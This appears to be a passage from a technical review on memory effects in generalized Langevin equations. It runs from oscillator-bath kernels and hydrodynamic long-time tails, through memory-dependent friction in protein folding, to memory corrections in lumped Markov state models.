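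With a single oscillator, the kernel is a cosine, which never decays. With many oscillators, it is a sum of cosines that all start at their maximum and then drift out of step, so their positive and negative contributions cancel.

If ten oscillators have frequencies 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, each with weight 1/10 in the kernel, the kernel starts at 1 and first reaches zero at a time of about 0.29. It then stays below 0.3 in size until shortly before 6.28, when all ten cosines are back in step and the kernel returns to 1. With a hundred equally weighted oscillators at frequencies 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, the kernel initially falls about as fast but does not return to 1 until 62.8. The range of the frequencies determines how quickly the kernel falls, and their spacing determines when it returns.

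Irregular frequencies have no common period. Ariel and Vanden-Eijnden, in *A strong limit theorem in Kac-Zwanzig model*, drew N frequencies at random and compared the kernel with its limit for infinitely many oscillators. At any time, the mean squared difference is at most 2/N times the square of the kernel's initial value. For 10,000 oscillators, the root-mean-square difference is at most about 1.4 per cent of that initial value. They also proved that the particle's path approaches a solution of the limiting equation, with a random noise term built from the bath's initial state.

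Their result holds over any fixed stretch of time, but not over unlimited time, because almost every state of a mechanical system confined to a finite region of its state space eventually recurs to any desired accuracy, though the wait is usually astronomically long. This is a theorem of Henri Poincaré, which Chakraborty (2026) states and proves in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*. Zwanzig replaced the sum over frequencies with an integral and remarked that the only serious effect was to eliminate these recurrences. Ahmadi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility from Inaccessible Endogenous Quantum Histories*, found a similar contrast in simulations of quantum lattices. Ordinary interactions spread the hidden motion over many frequencies, and the initial order did not return during the main period of relaxation. When Ahmadi made the frequencies multiples of a common one, an ordered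 state reappeared.

Zwanzig's example uses a spectrum borrowed from the vibrations of solids, in which the number of oscillators grows as the square of the frequency up to a cutoff ω_D. With equal coupling constants, this growth cancels the ωⱼ² in the denominator of the kernel, so all frequencies up to the cutoff contribute equally. The kernel is then proportional to sin(ω_D s)/s, which the ten oscillators above approximate coarsely. If the velocity hardly changes during a time 1/ω_D, we can take it out of the memory integral, which leaves a friction force −γv(t), where γ is the area under the kernel. This is Langevin's friction of 1908, derived here from mechanics for a particle under any outside force.

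The bath's frequencies and couplings can be chosen to produce any given memory kernel, according to *Brownian Motion and Langevin Equations*, the first chapter of Zwanzig's later textbook. For instance, if the weight of each frequency is proportional to 1/(1 + ω²τ²), the kernel decays as e^(−s/τ).

### The exponential kernel

An exponential kernel is simple enough to show precisely how much error the Markovian approximation makes. Suppose that no outside force acts on the particle and that

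Γ(s) = (γ/τ) e^(−s/τ)

Here τ is the memory time. The area under the kernel is γ whatever the value of τ, so changing τ changes the memory without changing the total friction. Let C(t) be the autocorrelation function of the velocity, scaled so that C(0) = 1. Without memory it obeys dC/dt = −γC, and so C = e^(−γt). With memory,

dC/dt = −∫₀ᵗ (γ/τ) e^(−s/τ) C(t−s) ds

Differentiating once more removes the integral, because the derivative of an exponential is proportional to the exponential itself:

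τC″ + C′ + γC = 0

A trial solution e^(λt) satisfies this equation if τλ² + λ + γ = 0, which gives

λ = [−1 ± √(1 − 4γτ)] / 2τ

For γ = 1 and τ = 0.01, the two decay rates are about 1.01 and 99. Without memory the single rate is 1. The initial conditions C(0) = 1 and C′(0) = 0 fix the solution:

C(t) = 1.0103 e^(−1.0102t) − 0.0103 e^(−98.99t)

The fast part is gone after a few hundredths of a time unit. It makes C start out flat, while the memoryless solution falls at once with slope −1. The friction force takes about τ to build up, and until then the particle keeps its velocity.

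Longer memory times, still with γ = 1, give these values:

| Memory time τ | Decay rates | C at t = 1 | C at t = 2 | C at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 and 98.99 | 0.368 | 0.134 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 and 8.87 | 0.371 | 0.120 | 0.013 |
| 0.25 | 2 (both) | 0.406 | 0.092 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.5, with oscillation | 0.660 | 0.151 | −0.153 |

At τ = 0.1 the memoryless equation is fairly accurate at first, but by t = 4 it is almost 50% too high. Once γτ exceeds 1/4, the square root becomes imaginary and C oscillates. The negative value in the last row means that at t = 4 the particle tends to move opposite to its initial direction. A memoryless friction force can only slow a particle down, so no choice of γ could reproduce this.

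The oscillation arises because the kernel is nearly constant at γ/τ for times much shorter than τ. The memory term is then about −(γ/τ)[x(t) − x(0)], which is the force of a spring attached to the starting point. Fatkullin notes that such damped oscillations give a qualitatively correct picture of particles in real liquids.

The memory has no effect on how fast the particle diffuses in the long run. Integrating the equation for C over all times shows that the area under C equals 1/γ for every row of the table. The diffusion coefficient is this area multiplied by kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. We therefore cannot determine from the diffusion coefficient alone whether the friction has a memory.

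### Removing memory by adding a variable

One can keep the effect of an exponential kernel without storing the past. Let u be the total force that the bath exerts, made up of the memory term and the noise. If the noise is Gaussian and its correlation decays with the same time τ, the two variables obey

dv/dt = u

du/dt = −u/τ − (γ/τ)v + W(t)

where W(t) is a fresh random push at every moment, independent of all earlier ones. Solving the second equation for u and inserting the result into the first recovers the exponential kernel. The pair of v and u therefore has the Markov property, even though v alone does not.

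This reverses the elimination of b in the first example, since weights that shrink by a constant factor at every step are the discrete form of an exponential. Zwanzig makes the same point in his textbook chapter with a mass on a spring in a viscous fluid. The equations for its position and momentum together have no memory, but the equation for position alone has an exponential memory kernel. If the friction is very strong, the kernel becomes so short that one can ignore the memory and describe the motion by position only.

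A kernel that is a sum of several exponentials needs one added variable for each, and a decaying oscillation needs two. Physicists call such equations quasi-Markovian. They are convenient to simulate because a computer updates only a few extra numbers at each step instead of summing over the whole history. A kernel that falls as a power of time is harder to treat because it is a mixture of infinitely many exponentials, some arbitrarily slow. A finite number of added variables can therefore approximate it only over a limited range of times.

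### Conditions for a Markovian approximation

The Markovian approximation replaces v(t−s) in the memory integral with v(t) and extends the integral to infinity. Both steps require the kernel to decay practically to zero before the resolved variables change much. For the exponential kernel, γτ must be much smaller than 1. With several resolved variables, Fatkullin multiplies the matrix of relaxation rates by the matrix of noise correlation times and requires every entry of the product to be much smaller than 1.

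The usual reason to expect that memory can be dropped for a Brownian particle is its large mass. At temperature T, a particle of mass M typically moves at about √(kT/M), while the surrounding molecules, of mass m, move at about √(kT/m). If M is much larger than m, the molecules rearrange many times before the particle's velocity changes appreciably.

However, this argument compares the particle with single molecules, and a large group of molecules can change much more slowly than any of its members. Memory can be dropped only if the discarded part of the system contains no slow quantity coupled to the resolved variables. The most common slow quantities are conserved ones, since a local excess of momentum or energy cannot vanish and can only spread. Such a quantity adds a slow component to the kernel, which may be so small that the kernel appears to have decayed to zero when it has not. Adding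 the slow quantity to the resolved variables solves this problem.

The kernel must also have a finite area, because the area becomes the friction coefficient. The area under a single oscillator's cosine never converges as the upper limit grows. If a kernel falls as 1/√s, its area grows as the square root of the upper limit, so a longer experiment would yield a larger friction coefficient. Zwanzig's kernel, sin(ω_D s)/s, has a finite area even though its peaks fall only as 1/s, because successive positive and negative lobes nearly cancel.

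Whether the noise is Gaussian is separate from whether it has memory. A single oscillator with a thermal initial state produces exactly Gaussian noise, because the noise is a sum of two Gaussian numbers with fixed coefficients, but its memory kernel never decays. Kicks of a fixed size at independent random moments have no memory, but they are Gaussian only if they are so frequent that very many of them add up.

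For the oscillator bath, the distribution of initial states determines the distribution of the noise. Ariel and Vanden-Eijnden point out that the particle's path still converges when the bath starts from certain other distributions, but the noise may then no longer be Gaussian or have zero mean, and the fluctuation–dissipation relation fails. A short kernel therefore justifies a memoryless friction force, but the distribution of the noise has to be justified separately.

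### Long-time tails

Physicists long expected the velocity of a particle in a fluid to satisfy these conditions after a few collisions, so that its autocorrelation function would then decay exponentially. Berni Alder and Tom Wainwright tested this with computer simulations of collisions among many hard disks and hard spheres. Their 1970 paper showed that the correlation falls only as a power of time, as t^(−1) for disks and t^(−3/2) for spheres, as *Why Non-equilibrium is Different* (Dorfman, Kirkpatrick and Sengers, 2015) recounts. Such a slow decay is called a long-time tail.

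At long times, the ratio of a t^(−3/2) tail to a decaying exponential grows steadily. Between 10 and 100 units of time, the tail shrinks by a factor of about 32, while an exponential with a decay time of one unit shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁹.

These tails arise because momentum is conserved. When a moving particle slows down, its momentum passes to the surrounding fluid, where it spreads by diffusion. After a time t it occupies a region whose radius is roughly √(νt), where ν is the kinematic viscosity (viscosity divided by density). In three dimensions the volume of this region grows as t^(3/2). The same momentum is shared among more and more fluid, so the average flow in the region weakens as t^(−3/2). The particle is still inside the region and drifts with the flow. In two dimensions the region's area grows as t, which gives the t^(−1) tail of the disks.

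A flow pattern of wavelength ℓ decays exponentially at a rate proportional to ν/ℓ², so longer patterns decay more slowly. For any finite memory time, a large enough fluid has patterns that take longer to decay.

Looking back in *Generalized hydrodynamics* (1984), Alder and Alley described how a moving particle pushes fluid ahead of it, and how that fluid circles around and pushes the particle from behind. The simulated velocities of the neighbouring particles agreed with the equations of fluid dynamics after only ten collisions, when the vortex had spread over about three molecular diameters. A particle's velocity remained positively correlated with its initial value for many hundreds of collisions. Alder and Alley thought this tail mattered mainly because it showed that fluid dynamics works at such small distances and short times.

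Later simulations confirmed the tail over a wide range of densities. *Molecular-dynamics calculations of the velocity autocorrelation function* (1985) covers ten densities, with 108 to 4,000 spheres, and reports good agreement with a theory based on slowly decaying flows. The theory had to include the finite size of the simulated box, which removes the slowest flow patterns. In *Velocity autocorrelation functions of hard-sphere fluids*, Williams, Bryant and colleagues found the t^(−3/2) tail at every density below freezing. When the spheres filled between 45 and 48 per cent of the volume, the correlation first became negative, as in the last row of the table above, then turned positive again and followed the tail. A single exponential kernel could describe the negative correlation but not the return to a positive tail.

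For disks, the area under the t^(−1) tail grows without limit as the logarithm of time, so a longer measurement gives a larger diffusion coefficient. The area under the friction kernel is inversely proportional to the area under C, so it would be zero if the tail continued for ever. A Markovian approximation would then leave the particle with no friction. For spheres, both areas are finite, and the approximation gives the correct long-term diffusion.

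According to Alder and Alley, George Gabriel Stokes knew in the nineteenth century that a sphere moving through a continuous liquid would show the tail, but nobody dared to apply the result to a sphere the size of an atom. *Brownian motion at short time scales* (2012) credits Vladimirsky with the first study of these memory effects in Brownian motion, in 1945. *On the (hydrodynamic) memory in the theory of Brownian motion* argues that correct theories existed long before the simulations and that later authors overlooked them. It adds that the rotation of a suspended sphere also has a tail, which decays as t^(−5/2).

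### Why a heavy particle does not escape the tail

The argument from mass would suggest that the tail matters only for particles about as light as the molecules of the liquid. A rough calculation shows otherwise. Without memory, the velocity of a sphere with radius a and mass M decays in a time M/(6πρνa), where ρ is the density of the liquid. Momentum takes a time of about a²/ν to spread over a distance equal to the radius. The ratio of these times is

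(2/9) × (density of the sphere / density of the liquid)

The ratio of the velocity's decay time to the time momentum takes to spread over one radius does not depend on the sphere's size. For a sphere about as dense as the liquid, the velocity changes faster than the liquid can carry the momentum away, so the condition for a Markovian approximation fails at every size. A sphere with a radius of 2.25 micrometres in water is more than a trillion times heavier than a water molecule, yet its velocity would decay in 1.1 microseconds, while the momentum needs 5 microseconds to spread over one radius. A dust grain in air is perhaps a thousand times denser than its surroundings, so the ratio is above 200 and the memoryless equation works well.

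*A Rheological Analogue for Brownian Motion with Hydrodynamic Memory* (Makris, 2021) identifies the resulting memory term as essentially a half-order derivative of the velocity, an operation that gives the ordinary derivative when applied twice. This term adds up all past accelerations, each divided by the square root of the time since it occurred. No finite number of added variables reproduces it exactly. Treating the velocity of the liquid at every point as a resolved variable would remove this memory but would make the description much larger.

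Fluid dynamics also gives the size of the tail for a free sphere. Along one direction, the average product of the velocities at times 0 and t approaches

kT / [12ρ(πνt)^(3/2)]

which depends on neither the size nor the mass of the sphere. Integrating this tail shows how slowly ordinary diffusion sets in. The diffusion coefficient measured up to time t falls short of its final value by a fraction of about √(a²/(πνt)). For the sphere above, the shortfall is still 6 per cent after half a millisecond. The memoryless equation predicts a shortfall of less than 1 per cent after about 5 microseconds. Over several seconds the shortfall is negligible, and someone who only wants to know how far the particle wanders can ignore the memory.

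### Measurements on single particles

In 1984 Alder and Alley wrote that nobody had yet observed the tail in an experiment because it was so weak. Optical tweezers later made it possible to observe. They hold a single particle in a focused laser beam, which pulls it towards the centre like a weak spring, while a detector records its position.

*Spectral Analysis of Brownian Motion with its Rheological Analogues* (2026) shows that the velocity correlation is half the second time derivative of the mean squared displacement. In Albert Einstein's 1905 formula, the mean squared displacement grows in proportion to time, so its second derivative is zero, and so is the velocity correlation. To measure this correlation, an experiment must therefore resolve the small departures from Einstein's formula at short times.

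The trap in such an experiment must also be weak enough not to hide the effect. *Anisotropic memory effects in confined colloidal diffusion* (2008) used a sphere with a radius of 2.25 micrometres. The trap acts on the sphere but not on the liquid, and pulls the sphere back within a time 6πρνa/κ, where κ is the trap's stiffness. In water, this is about 2 milliseconds at a stiffness of 19 micronewtons per metre and 8 milliseconds at 5 micronewtons per metre. The t^(−3/2) tail emerged when the experimenters switched from the stiffer trap to the weaker one.

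Huang, Lukic and colleagues (2010), in *Direct observation of ballistic Brownian motion on a single particle*, used a faster detector, with a bandwidth of 75 megahertz and a precision finer than the diameter of an atom. They saw the particle move in a nearly straight line before the liquid had changed the particle's velocity. This motion corresponds to the flat start of C in the calculation above. Their velocity correlations agreed very well with a theory that includes the inertia of the particle, the inertia of the liquid and the memory. They say they were the first to determine the velocity autocorrelation function of a Brownian particle, although the 2008 experiment had already plotted it at the times where the tail appears.

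Franosch and Jeney (2010) calculated in *Persistent correlation of constrained colloidal motion* that even a weak trap has a significant influence at the times when the correlation would otherwise follow a power law, and that a nearby wall alters the decay by obstructing the flow. This fits the explanation from momentum conservation, since both a trap and a wall can take momentum away from the particle and the liquid together. The t^(−3/2) law therefore describes a free particle in a large volume of liquid, and an experiment shows it only over a limited range of times.

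The liquid's memory also affects the noise. *High-resolution detection of Brownian motion for quantitative Optical Tweezers experiments* (2012) gives the correlation of the random force, which has a part due to the memory in addition to the usual memoryless part. With the full theory, experimenters can calibrate the tweezers from the particle's random motion, but they need an explicit formula for that motion. Such a formula is available for a sphere in a simple liquid far from any wall. It may not exist for more complex systems, which have additional time scales.

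## Protein folding along one coordinate

A folding protein is a chain of amino acids that collapses in water from a loose coil into a definite shape. Its motion has many time scales and no explicit formula. A simulation of even a small protein follows thousands of atoms, but biophysicists usually describe the progress of folding by a single number, the reaction coordinate, which is the resolved variable here. The water and all other motions of the chain are the discarded variables, and some of these motions can be nearly as slow as the folding itself.

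### From thousands of atoms to one number

A common choice is the fraction of native contacts, Q. Dalton, Ayaz and colleagues (2022), in *Fast protein folding is governed by memory-dependent friction*, compute it from the positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid. They first list the native contacts, which are all pairs of these atoms that lie within 0.9 nanometres of each other in the folded structure and at least five places apart along the chain. At any later moment, each pair on the list contributes

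1 / (1 + e^(30(s − 1.6 s₀)))

where s is the present distance and s₀ the distance in the folded structure, both in nanometres. For a pair with s₀ = 0.6, the contribution is 0.95 at a distance of 0.86, 0.5 at 0.96 and 0.05 at 1.06. Q is the average over all pairs, so it is close to 1 when most of the contacts exist and close to 0 when few do. Structures with quite different sets of contacts can have the same Q.

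A histogram of Q over a long simulation gives the free energy U(Q), which is lowest where Q is most probable. For α3D, one of the proteins in the study, U(Q) has a minimum at 0.51 for the unfolded state, another at 0.75 for the folded state, and a barrier between them at 0.66. The barrier is 1.8 kT high from the unfolded side and 3.2 kT from the folded side.

### The memoryless prediction

In the simplest picture, the protein diffuses along Q until it happens to get over the barrier. If the friction γ has no memory and inertia is negligible, the average time to reach point b for the first time from a starting point a is

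(γ/kT) ∫ₐᵇ e^(U(x)/kT) [ ∫₋∞ˣ e^(−U(y)/kT) dy ] dx

The inner integral is large if there is a deep valley behind the protein that it keeps falling back into. The outer exponential gives the most weight to points near the top of the barrier. For a flat profile with a wall at the start, the formula gives half the diffusion time τ_D = γL²/kT, where L is the distance to cover. A barrier lengthens this time roughly in proportion to the exponential of its height divided by kT. For α3D, this exponential is about 6 for folding and about 25 for unfolding.

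The memory kernel enters this formula only through its area, γ. Two proteins with the same free energy and the same total friction should therefore fold equally fast, even if the friction's memory lasts a picosecond in one and a microsecond in the other.

### How memory speeds up and slows down barrier crossing

Richard Grote and James Hynes showed in 1980 why this is wrong. Near the top of a barrier, the force pushes a particle away from the top in proportion to its distance x from it. For a particle of mass 1, the average motion obeys

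d²x/dt² = ω_b² x − ∫₀ᵗ Γ(s) v(t−s) ds

where v is the velocity and ω_b measures how sharply the barrier curves. After a short initial period, x grows as e^(λt), and inserting this into the equation gives

λ² + λ Γ̂(λ) = ω_b², with Γ̂(λ) = ∫₀^∞ Γ(s) e^(−λs) ds

The crossing rate is λ/ω_b times the transition state theory estimate, which assumes that every particle reaching the top of the barrier crosses for good. According to *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026), that estimate is generally too high for reactions in liquids because many particles turn back.

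For the exponential kernel of the last section, Γ̂(λ) is γ/(1 + λτ). This is the part of the friction that can build up before the particle has left the top. With ω_b = 1 and γ = 10, the equation gives these values:

| Memory time τ | Effective friction | λ | Rate relative to no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.099 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.110 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.433 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.949 | 9.6 |

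The total friction is the same in every row. Memory speeds up the crossing because most of the friction acts too late to slow it.

Grote and Hynes assumed that enough particles in the valley always have the energy to reach the top, which is no longer true when the memory is very long. A particle gains its energy from the surroundings, through the same coupling that causes friction. If it oscillates in the valley at frequency Ω, the effective friction there is γ/(1 + Ω²τ²), which falls as 1/τ² at long memory times. The particle then needs a time proportional to τ² to gain enough energy, and crossing becomes slower than without memory. Dalton and colleagues accordingly say that Grote–Hynes theory accounts for the speed-up but not the slow-down.

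Tepper, Dalton and Netz (2024), in *Accurate Memory Kernel Extraction from Discretized Time-Series Data*, place the speed-up at memory times between roughly 0.01 and 10 diffusion times. The upper limit seems high for a single-exponential kernel. With negligible inertia and a barrier of 3 kT, the formula that Dalton and colleagues use for folding times gives a slow-down starting at a memory time of about 0.3 diffusion times. If the kernel also has fast components, the slow-down starts at longer memory times because the molecule can gain energy through those components.

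### Simulations of a helix and of eight proteins

Roland Netz's group at the Free University of Berlin has tested these ideas on simulated molecules. Cihan Ayaz and colleagues began in 2021 with alanine-9, a chain of nine identical amino acids that folds into a helix. Their coordinate was the average length of the hydrogen bonds that hold the helix together. For a 10-microsecond trajectory of this molecule, Tepper and colleagues report a kernel that is a sum of five exponentials, with decay times from 7 femtoseconds to 5.7 nanoseconds. Its average memory time, weighted by each exponential's share of the friction, is 1 nanosecond. The diffusion time is 6.8 nanoseconds and the folding time is 58 nanoseconds, so the molecule is well inside the range where memory should speed up folding. The component with a decay time of 4.1 nanoseconds supplies 17 per cent of the friction but about two-thirds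 of the average memory time.

When Tepper and colleagues simulated the generalised Langevin equation with this kernel, folding and unfolding took as long as in the full simulation. Dalton and colleagues report that a memoryless model can't reproduce both times, either for alanine chains or for their proteins, even if its friction varies along the coordinate so that a modeller can adjust a whole curve instead of one number. The friction curve that gives the right folding times differs from the one that gives the right unfolding times, and a memoryless model can have only one.

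Dalton and colleagues analyzed trajectories of eight fast-folding proteins that David Shaw's group had computed on Anton, a supercomputer built for molecular simulation. The proteins have between 10 and 80 amino acids, and the trajectories last from about 100 microseconds to 3 milliseconds. They extracted the kernel for Q with a Volterra equation, as described earlier, and fitted it with two or three exponentials. The slowest exponential decays in 92 nanoseconds for villin and 260 nanoseconds for the λ-repressor. Weighting all three exponentials by their friction gives average memory times of about 70 and 190 nanoseconds, respectively. For α3D, the area under the kernel stops growing only after about 10 microseconds.

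Across the eight proteins, the memory times are at most comparable to the folding times and usually shorter. But they are much longer than the successful crossing from the valley to the barrier top, in some cases a hundred times longer. Most of the time before folding is spent in failed attempts. During the crossing, the friction on the protein therefore still depends on its earlier movements in the valley, and the slow part of the friction doesn't have time to respond to the crossing.

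Dalton and colleagues then predicted the average folding and unfolding times of each protein, 16 times in all, and compared them with the simulations. They measured each time up to the top of the barrier. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the logarithm and the factor by which a prediction is typically wrong. The factors are correct only if the logarithms are natural, which is consistent with the study's largest discrepancy of about tenfold.

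| Basis of the prediction | Logarithmic error | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy alone, after fitting a line | 1.98 | 7.2 |
| Diffusion time alone | 1.51 | 4.5 |
| Free energy and friction without memory | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Free energy and friction with memory | 0.86 | 2.4 |

The memoryless predictions were mostly too slow, by up to a factor of ten. Including memory improved the overall agreement but not the predictions for chignolin, villin and protein G. The remaining errors are large, although nobody fitted the theory to these proteins' folding times. Some of the discrepancy may be statistical. *Memory and Friction*, a 2024 review, mentions a 707-microsecond trajectory with only 12 folding and unfolding events, and an average over a dozen random waiting times is uncertain by roughly 30 per cent.

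Folding times are a better test of the fitted kernels than subdiffusion, because a folding time is a first-passage time, which depends on the whole path. In subdiffusion, the mean squared displacement grows more slowly than in proportion to time. *Hierarchical friction memory leads to subdiffusive configurational dynamics of fast-folding proteins* (Klimek, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the kernels reproduce this behavior, and *Memory and Friction* (2024) reports that the displacement grows as time to the power 0.4 for one protein and 0.5 for another. However, some agreement is expected, because the displacement and the kernel both come from correlations between pairs of moments in the same trajectory.

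Dalton and colleagues also conclude that friction matters more than barriers in determining how fast proteins fold. The total friction grows as the 2.8th power of the number of amino acids, while barrier height shows no relation to that number. They add that the set of proteins is biased, because Shaw's group chose proteins that fold quickly and temperatures at which they fold and unfold often. Under these conditions, all barriers are low.

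### A property of the protein or of the coordinate

These numbers can be correct without proteins having a long memory, because memory can arise from describing the protein by Q alone. Suppose that a chain has to untangle a loop before it can fold, and that the untangling leaves Q unchanged. Along Q, the protein then appears to wait for no reason. The obstacle is missing from the free energy along Q, so it appears as slow friction. If a second coordinate tracked the loop, the same obstacle would be an ordinary barrier, and much of the memory would disappear. Widder and Schilling mean this when they call the memory term a coupling term.

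Dalton and colleagues concede that Q is a "poor" coordinate if judged by its memory. But *Memory and Friction* cites an earlier analysis of the same simulations that found Q to be the best coordinate for finding transition states, which researchers often take as a sign of little memory. Dalton and colleagues also tried the distance between the chain's ends, its overall radius and its deviation from the folded structure, and the memory times were typically about as long as the diffusion time. Long memory is therefore not peculiar to Q, but these are all standard measures of shape, and none was designed to minimise memory.

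A stronger candidate is the committor, which Weare and Dinner call arguably the optimal reaction coordinate. It is the probability that a molecule in a given state will fold before it unfolds. It is 0 in the unfolded state, 1 in the folded state and ½ at a transition state, whatever route the molecule takes. One can calculate the folding rate exactly, without a memory kernel, if the committor is known for every full state. Grote–Hynes theory and its relatives also assume a single well-defined route between the folded and unfolded states, whereas the committor can handle many competing routes.

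However, the committor takes a lot of computation to estimate. The direct method starts many simulations from the same structure and counts how many fold first. With 100 simulations from a transition state, the estimate is still uncertain by 0.05, and the whole procedure must be repeated for each new structure. Machine learning reduces the computation by fitting one function to data from many structures. But the committor depends on the full state, and Weare and Dinner point out that the motion of a reduced set of variables generally has memory again.

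The other remedy is to add a coordinate. Kiefer, Ayaz and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of multi-dimensionality and off-diagonal non-Markovian friction coupling*, extend the equation to several coordinates, with friction kernels that also link the motion of one to the force on another. The one-coordinate simulations already use extra variables of a kind, replacing each exponential in the kernel with a variable that has no memory. Whether these variables correspond to anything recognisable in the protein, such as the position of a loop, is an open question. If they do, a second structural coordinate could replace them.

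*A Toolbox for Quantifying Memory in Dynamics Along Reaction Coordinates* (2021), by contrast, concludes that folding along Q is effectively memoryless for a variant of the WW domain, a small protein that is also among Dalton's eight. The study uses long trajectories from Shaw's group to test whether applying the probabilities for one time step twice gives the correct probabilities for two steps, as it must if the motion is memoryless. The trajectories violated this rule only at intervals below about 100 nanoseconds, most strongly in the folded state, while folding takes more than a microsecond.

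The two results are compatible. A memory of tens of nanoseconds can change the chance that any one attempt to cross the barrier succeeds, while attempts a microsecond apart remain independent of each other. Folding events then follow memoryless statistics, but the memoryless friction formula gives the wrong rate. For this protein, a model that only counts jumps between folded and unfolded states, with rates taken from data, can omit the kernel, but calculating the rate from the free energy and the friction requires it. The kernel is hard to observe directly because, according to Tepper and colleagues, experiments typically record a molecule only about once per microsecond.

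The memory depends on the coordinate, as the sceptics say, and so does the free-energy barrier. *How the diffusivity profile reduces the arbitrariness of protein folding free energies* compares several coordinates for the same trajectory of a helix-forming peptide, and only some of them show a barrier between the folded and unfolded states. The coordinate alone does not determine the memory, because in *pH modulates friction memory effects in protein folding* (2024), the memory of α3D also changes with the acidity of the water. The conclusion most vulnerable to the sceptics' objection is that friction matters more than barriers, because some of what counts as friction along one coordinate could count as a barrier along another. The objection does not affect the finding that a model with memoryless friction along Q predicts the wrong folding times.

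### Several exact equations for one coordinate

Even with the coordinate fixed, the friction depends on the projection. Héry and colleagues derive four exact equations for a single coordinate, and the friction kernel varies along the coordinate in only two of them. Since all four are exact, whether a protein has more friction in its folded state depends on which equation is used.

The effective mass is less arbitrary, because it is the same in all four equations if the velocities at each value of the coordinate are Gaussian. It equals kT divided by the mean squared velocity at a given value, so it varies along the coordinate. Most earlier work, including that of Dalton and colleagues, used a constant mass, which makes the equation approximate.

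Héry and colleagues compared this approximate equation with two of the exact ones for villin. The three memory kernels were almost identical, but the noise was nearly Gaussian in the approximate equation, which has a constant mass, and clearly non-Gaussian in the exact ones. A simulation that draws Gaussian noise therefore discards more of the noise's structure when it starts from an exact equation, and may lose some of the benefit of using one.

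*Reaction-Coordinate-Dependent Non-Markovian Friction Governs Protein-Folding Dynamics*, also from Netz's group, tests the equations on folding times for six of the proteins. With a kernel that varies along Q, the friction was highest in the folded state for every protein except the λ-repressor. The authors attribute this to tightly packed amino acids rubbing against each other. Allowing both mass and friction to vary clearly improved the predicted times for villin, the WW domain and Trp-cage, the three proteins whose friction varies most. It made little difference for the others, and for the λ-repressor the approximate equation did slightly better, perhaps because its errors cancelled.

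An exact equation with a varying mass and a uniform kernel did almost as well as the one in which both vary. Much of the improvement therefore does not depend on friction that varies along Q, which weakens the case for treating the friction profile as a direct picture of the protein's interior. The equations are also exact only before fitting. To extract the varying kernel, the researchers assumed that Q stays near its starting value while the velocity correlations last, and they simulated the equation with Gaussian noise.

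The varying kernel also needs more data, because the researchers had to estimate correlations separately at each value of Q. They could follow it for only 4 to 40 nanoseconds, compared with 40 microseconds for a uniform kernel. They tested the effect of the shorter window on the uniform kernel and judged it small for nearly all the proteins. For the λ-repressor, however, the slowest memory time in their fits of the constant-mass equation falls from 268 to 38 nanoseconds, and the total friction halves. The memoryless folding time is proportional to the total friction, so it would also halve, and so would the apparent speed-up due to memory.

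## Molecular states lumped into groups

Chemists can sort a molecule's shapes into a finite number of states and count its jumps between them, instead of following a coordinate. To build such a Markov state model, they simulate the molecule, assign each recorded configuration to a state, and choose a fixed interval called the lag time. For each state, they then count where the molecule is one lag time later. Dividing these counts by their total gives one row of the transition matrix, the table of probabilities for moving between states. The model assumes that only the present state matters, so multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities for two lag times, and further multiplication gives them for longer times. Many short simulations can therefore be combined to predict events that take far longer than any one of them.

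The resolved variable is now the label of the state. Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, collected separate statements from specialists who have developed these models since the early 2000s. Two of them, Michael O'Connor and Xuhui Huang, describe the model as a projection of the molecule's full motion onto discrete states, which generally leaves a memory. The projection replaces any quantity by its equilibrium average within each state. Mori's and Zwanzig's projections coincide here, because any function of the label assigns one number to each state and is therefore a linear combination of the states' indicator functions.

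### Merging two states out of three

Suppose that a molecule has three states, A, B1 and B2, with these probabilities for one step:

| From | to A | to B1 | to B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In equilibrium the molecule spends a third of its time in each state. If an observer can't tell B1 from B2, or merges them for simplicity, the new state B contains both in equal shares. The probability of moving from B to A is then the average of 0.1 and 0, which is 0.05.

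The merged model gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815 that a molecule starting in A is in A after two steps. The true value is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A molecule that has just left A must be in B1 and returns with probability 0.1, but the merged model treats it as if it might already be in B2. The difference of 0.005 is the first memory correction.

Merging is exact for every starting distribution if all states within a group have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups. This condition is called lumpability. The chain above breaks it because B1 moves to A with probability 0.1 and B2 never does. If the row for B2 were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the condition would hold, and B1 and B2 could be merged exactly.

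Real molecules almost never satisfy lumpability exactly, so modellers rely on fast mixing within each group. If B1 and B2 exchange with probability 0.5 per step instead of 0.1, with the other probabilities adjusted so that each row still sums to 1, the first memory correction is still 0.005 but the next is only −0.00025. This is because, after one step, the molecule's state within B barely depends on where it entered. With the original slow exchange, each correction is 0.75 times the one before.

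### Obtaining the memory matrices from data

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the merged transition matrices for one, two and three steps, each counted directly from the trajectories, and let T₀ be the identity matrix. The memory matrices M follow from writing each T as a sum over the past:

Tₙ = M₁Tₙ₋₁ + M₂Tₙ₋₂ + … + MₙT₀

Here M₁ is simply T₁, the Markov term. Every later matrix is whatever the earlier ones fail to explain:

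Mₙ = Tₙ − M₁Tₙ₋₁ − M₂Tₙ₋₂ − … − Mₙ₋₁T₁

In the example, the entry of M₂ for returning to A is 0.82 − 0.815 = 0.005. For three steps, the true return probability is 0.755. M₁ and M₂ contribute 0.747 and 0.00425, which leaves 0.00375 for M₃. This is the matrix form of the Volterra procedure for recovering a kernel.

Siqin Cao, Xuhui Huang and colleagues introduced quasi-Markov state models in 2020, using a version of this recursion in continuous time. Sartore, Teichmann and Stock (2024), in *Markov-type state models to describe non-Markovian dynamics*, write their equation as

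dT(t)/dt = T′(0)T(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s) T(t−s) ds

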